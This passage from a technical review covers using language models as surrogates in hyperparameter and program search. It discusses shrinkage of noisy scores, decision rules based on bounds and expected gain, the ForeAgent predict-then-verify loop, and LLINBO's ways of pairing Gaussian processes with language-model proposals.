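The best decoding method also depended on the model's training. Beam search gave better uncertainty estimates more often in a version of Llama 3 8B trained only on example answers than in the version also trained on preferences. An uncertainty estimate therefore needs to be retested when the decoding method or model version changes.

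For searches over programs, the results on code are the most worrying. Nearly every combination scored below zero, meaning that programs with high uncertainty were more likely to pass their tests than programs with low uncertainty. The models were small and older, and the statistical error on the code task was large. The measure also compares outputs for different problems, while a search compares candidates for the same problem. Still, the results give builders reason not to assume that a model's most probable program is the one most likely to work.

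### Rules for complete candidates

Once the candidates are complete, the search can combine each score with its typical error. Scores with large errors should count for less, and shrinking them towards the pool's average does this. If the true values have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and a candidate has score $x$ with typical error $e$, then

$$\mu = m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}(x-m), \qquad \sigma = \frac{s\,e}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

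This is the winner's curse correction with a separate $e$ for each candidate, so it can change the ranking. Random configurations from an audit can supply $m$, $s$ and $e$.

What the search should do with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depends on what happens next:

- If it must return a candidate now, it should return the one with the highest $\mu$.
- If a bad result would be costly, a lower bound such as $\mu - 2\sigma$ gives up some expected accuracy for safety. The cautious 10% prediction of Park and colleagues serves the same purpose, because an overestimate leaves the search with too few attempts.
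- If many tests remain, an upper bound such as $\mu + 2\sigma$ favours candidates that may turn out much better than expected.
- If one test remains and the search may return any candidate afterwards, it should run the test whose result is expected to improve the final choice most.

The last rule needs a calculation. Let $\mu^*$ be the highest $\mu$ in the pool, and let $\mu_{\text{other}}$ be the highest among the candidates that the search doesn't test. After a test with result $y$, the search returns whichever is higher, so the expected gain is

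$$\text{gain} = \text{average of } \max(y,\mu_{\text{other}}) - \mu^*.$$

Suppose the pool's true accuracies have a mean of 88% and a standard deviation of 2 points, and three configurations get the scores below. Configuration B is unusual, so its score has a large error.

| Candidate | Score | Error $e$ | Shrunk score $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | $\mu-2\sigma$ | $\mu+2\sigma$ | Gain from a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
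| A | 91.0 | 1.0 | 90.4 | 0.9 | 88.6 | 92.2 | 0.29 |
| B | 93.0 | 4.0 | 89.0 | 1.8 | 85.4 | 92.6 | 0.22 |
| C | 90.4 | 0.5 | 90.3 | 0.5 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 0.13 |

B has the highest score but the lowest shrunk score. A search that must return a candidate now should choose A, or C if a poor result would be harmful. If many tests remain, the search should train B because it has the highest upper bound.

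With one test left, A is the best candidate to test, even though it is already the favourite. There is a 44% chance that A's result falls below C's shrunk score, in which case the search returns C. Testing C would change the choice more often than testing B (39% of the time compared with 22%), but would gain less on average because C can't be much better than A. If 0.29 points of accuracy isn't worth another training run, the search can stop and return A.

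These results depend on accurate error estimates. If the surrogate had understated B's error as 1 point, B's shrunk score would be 92.0, and B would win on the average, the lower bound and the upper bound. The calculation also assumes that the three errors are independent and that the test is exact. If the surrogate overrates a feature that two configurations share, testing one also gives information about the other, which the formula ignores.

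### Predicting before running

Zheng and colleagues' work on machine-learning programs shows such a decision inside a working search. Two AI agents had written 895 programs for 26 competition tasks, and the study drew 18,438 pairs from them. The best model judged 61.5% of the pairs correctly.

Running a program is also an imperfect guide to its final result. An agent usually judges a program by its validation score, measured on data held back from training, while the final result depends on separate test data. Choosing by validation score identified the better program in 72.2% of pairs. The prediction is therefore about halfway in accuracy between guessing and running the program, and it takes seconds instead of hours.

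Their agent, ForeAgent, uses the predictions in a predict-then-verify loop:

1. Propose ten changes to the current program.
2. Have the language model compare the new versions in pairs, and use a comparison only if its stated confidence is at least 0.7.
3. Run the one version that comes out on top.
4. Use its validation score to decide how to continue, and return to step 1.

The threshold can help because accuracy rose with stated confidence, even if 0.7 doesn't mean 70%.

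Zheng and colleagues compared ForeAgent with AIDE, the agent it builds on, using five scientific tasks with a limit of 12 hours and three runs per task. They report that ForeAgent reached its best performance in a sixth of the time and beat 6% more of the human competitors on average. When ForeAgent changed a program to improve it, the test result improved 53.5% of the time, compared with 30.4% for AIDE. Running the top two versions in each round instead of only the top one lowered the final score, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to more exposure to noisy validation scores.

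### What 61.5% accuracy can support

The bell-curve model from the discussion of the winner's curse gives a rough idea of how much such a predictor should help. If predictions and true values follow bell curves, a share $a$ of correct pairs corresponds to a correlation of

$$r = \sin\bigl(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\bigr).$$

That gives 0.35 for the language model and 0.64 for the validation score. A search that picks the top candidate by either measure recovers that share of the possible gain. The average maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54, so the candidate with the best prediction out of ten is truly better than the average candidate by about $0.35 \times 1.54 \approx 0.54$ standard deviations. For three draws the average maximum is 0.85, so running three randomly chosen programs and keeping the one with the highest validation score also gains $0.64 \times 0.85 \approx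 0.54$. Running only the top prediction out of ten is therefore about as good as running three programs chosen at random and keeping the best.

A threefold saving is good for a predictor that is wrong on almost four pairs in ten. The reported speed-up is larger, at sixfold, perhaps because savings add up when each round starts from a better program, but five tasks with three runs each are too few to establish that figure. The threefold estimate may also be too high, because Zheng and colleagues removed ambiguous pairs from their collection, whereas ten changes to the same program are often close in quality.

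The same accuracy is too low to justify discarding candidates permanently. When the model ranked five programs, its first choice was the best one in 31.1% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. A search that ran only the first choice would usually miss the best program, which does little harm if similar ideas come up again in later rounds. If the pool is fixed, the predictions should set the order in which programs run, and the lower-ranked ones should stay in the queue. The final program needs a real run in either case.

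Averages also hide large differences between tasks. The best model was right on 76.4% of pairs for matching patent phrases but on only 38.7% for predicting forest types from map data, and its accuracy was below 50% on 7 of the 26 tasks. One of those seven tasks had only ten pairs, but each of the others had at least 210. A search works on one task at a time, so on some tasks this predictor would steer it towards the worse programs. The agent can check for this during the search by comparing the model's predictions with the real results for each new pair. After 20 independent pairs, a predictor with 60% accuracy still has about a one-in-four chance of getting half or fewer right, so a check this small can detect a very bad predictor but can't confirm that a modest one is better than chance.

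### Giving the uncertainty to a statistical model

A builder can take $\sigma$ from a Gaussian process and use the language model only to propose configurations, instead of repairing the language model's own uncertainty. *LLINBO* (Chang, Azvar and colleagues, 2025) presents three ways to do this. In every round, the Gaussian process picks the configuration with the highest upper confidence bound, and the language model proposes one of its own.

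**Transient** switches from the language model to the Gaussian process over time. In round $t$ of a search with $T$ tests, it follows the Gaussian process with probability $t^2/T$, capped at 1. With 30 training runs, the language model chooses about three of them on average and none after the fifth round.

**Justify** tests the language model's proposal only if the proposal's upper confidence bound under the Gaussian process is within a tolerance of the highest bound available. The tolerance shrinks as $1/t$, so later proposals need bounds closer to the highest.

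**Constrained** reshapes the Gaussian process:

1. Draw many imagined results for the proposal from the Gaussian process.
2. Keep those that exceed the highest mean it predicts anywhere.
3. Add each kept result to the history as if it were real, and recompute the predictions.
4. Average these predictions and choose the next test from them. If step 2 keeps nothing, ignore the proposal.

The proposal can then raise the predictions for its whole neighbourhood, and the search may test a configuration near it. The number of draws falls from 10,000 in round 1 to 100 in round 10. Suppose each draw for a proposal has a 0.1% chance of beating the Gaussian process's highest predicted mean. In round 1, at least one draw will almost certainly beat it, so the proposal will have an effect. In round 10, the chance that at least one draw beats it is about 10%.

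Chang and colleagues prove that none of the three methods does lasting harm, however bad the language model's proposals are. Cumulative regret, the total gap between the tested configurations and the best one, grows at the same rate as in ordinary Bayesian optimization, apart from logarithmic factors for Constrained. The proof assumes that the function being optimized is smooth in the sense defined by the kernel. Because the result describes growth over many tests, a useless language model could still waste a few early ones. With Transient, it would waste about three tests out of 30, which is a real loss on a small budget.

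In the experiments, GPT-3.5 made the proposals for six standard test functions and several tuning tasks, with ten repetitions each. The combined methods beat both ordinary Bayesian optimization and LLAMBO on almost every task, though their early lead shrank as results came in. Some of that lead may come from the starting points, which the language model chose for the combined methods but which were random for Bayesian optimization. When the researchers replaced the language model's proposals with random ones, Transient and Constrained kept improving and generally beat random search.

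The extra computing time was small. On a tuning task with random forests, a whole search took 49 seconds with Bayesian optimization, 278 with Transient, 668 with Justify, 719 with Constrained and 3,628 with LLAMBO. Transient was the fastest of the new methods because it doesn't query the language model in rounds that follow the Gaussian process.

Chang and colleagues also tuned five settings of a 3D printer to avoid stringing, the thin threads of plastic that a nozzle leaves between parts. Each print took several hours. After ten prints, Transient had almost eliminated the threads. Bayesian optimization reduced them but left more than Transient did, and LLAMBO showed no downward trend. Each method was run only once, so the experiment shows that Transient works on real equipment but is weak evidence about which method is best.

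In *Janus*, the source of the earlier protein example, the language model instead writes programs that score candidates, and real results are used to calibrate those programs. If a finished program doesn't call the model, it gives the same candidate the same score every time, so the wording of a prompt can no longer change the scores during the search. It can also score a large pool with little compute. A few real results may be enough to adjust a few constants in the program, but changing constants won't add an important property of the candidates that the program leaves out.

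### When results are few

The best argument for letting the language model score candidates directly is that a statistical model has almost no data to learn from at the start. With five results and ten hyperparameters, most new configurations are far from any tested one, and a Gaussian process predicts roughly the average for them. LLAMBO's advantage in prediction over a Gaussian process was largest when there were few past results. In Lei and Cooper's search with XGBoost, the language model finished behind two conventional surrogates after 23 tests. A search limited to eight tests may end before a Gaussian process becomes useful.

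The evidence on whole searches conflicts. LLAMBO had the lowest average regret over 50 tuning tasks in its own study, but Chang and colleagues found that its progress often stalled. Both studies used GPT-3.5 but on different tasks, and the searches don't separate the effect of LLAMBO's scores from that of its proposals. Chang and colleagues still use the language model in their own method, relying on it most when there are few results.

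A Gaussian process is also hard to apply to some candidates because it needs a measure of how similar two candidates are. For learning rates and tree depths, that measure is a distance between numbers, but there is no obvious choice for programs or written plans. Zheng and colleagues' comparisons don't need such a measure because the language model reads the code.

A builder can combine the two kinds of surrogate. The language model can score configurations from the problem description alone, and a Gaussian process can learn the difference between those scores and the real results. Before there are any results, the predicted means equal the language model's scores. As results come in, the Gaussian process corrects the scores wherever those of nearby configurations were too high or too low, and it supplies $\sigma$. This has the same structure as the formula of Han and colleagues, with the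 language model in place of the fast simulator. The prompt has to leave out past results and stay the same throughout, since otherwise the scores would change while the Gaussian process was learning their errors.
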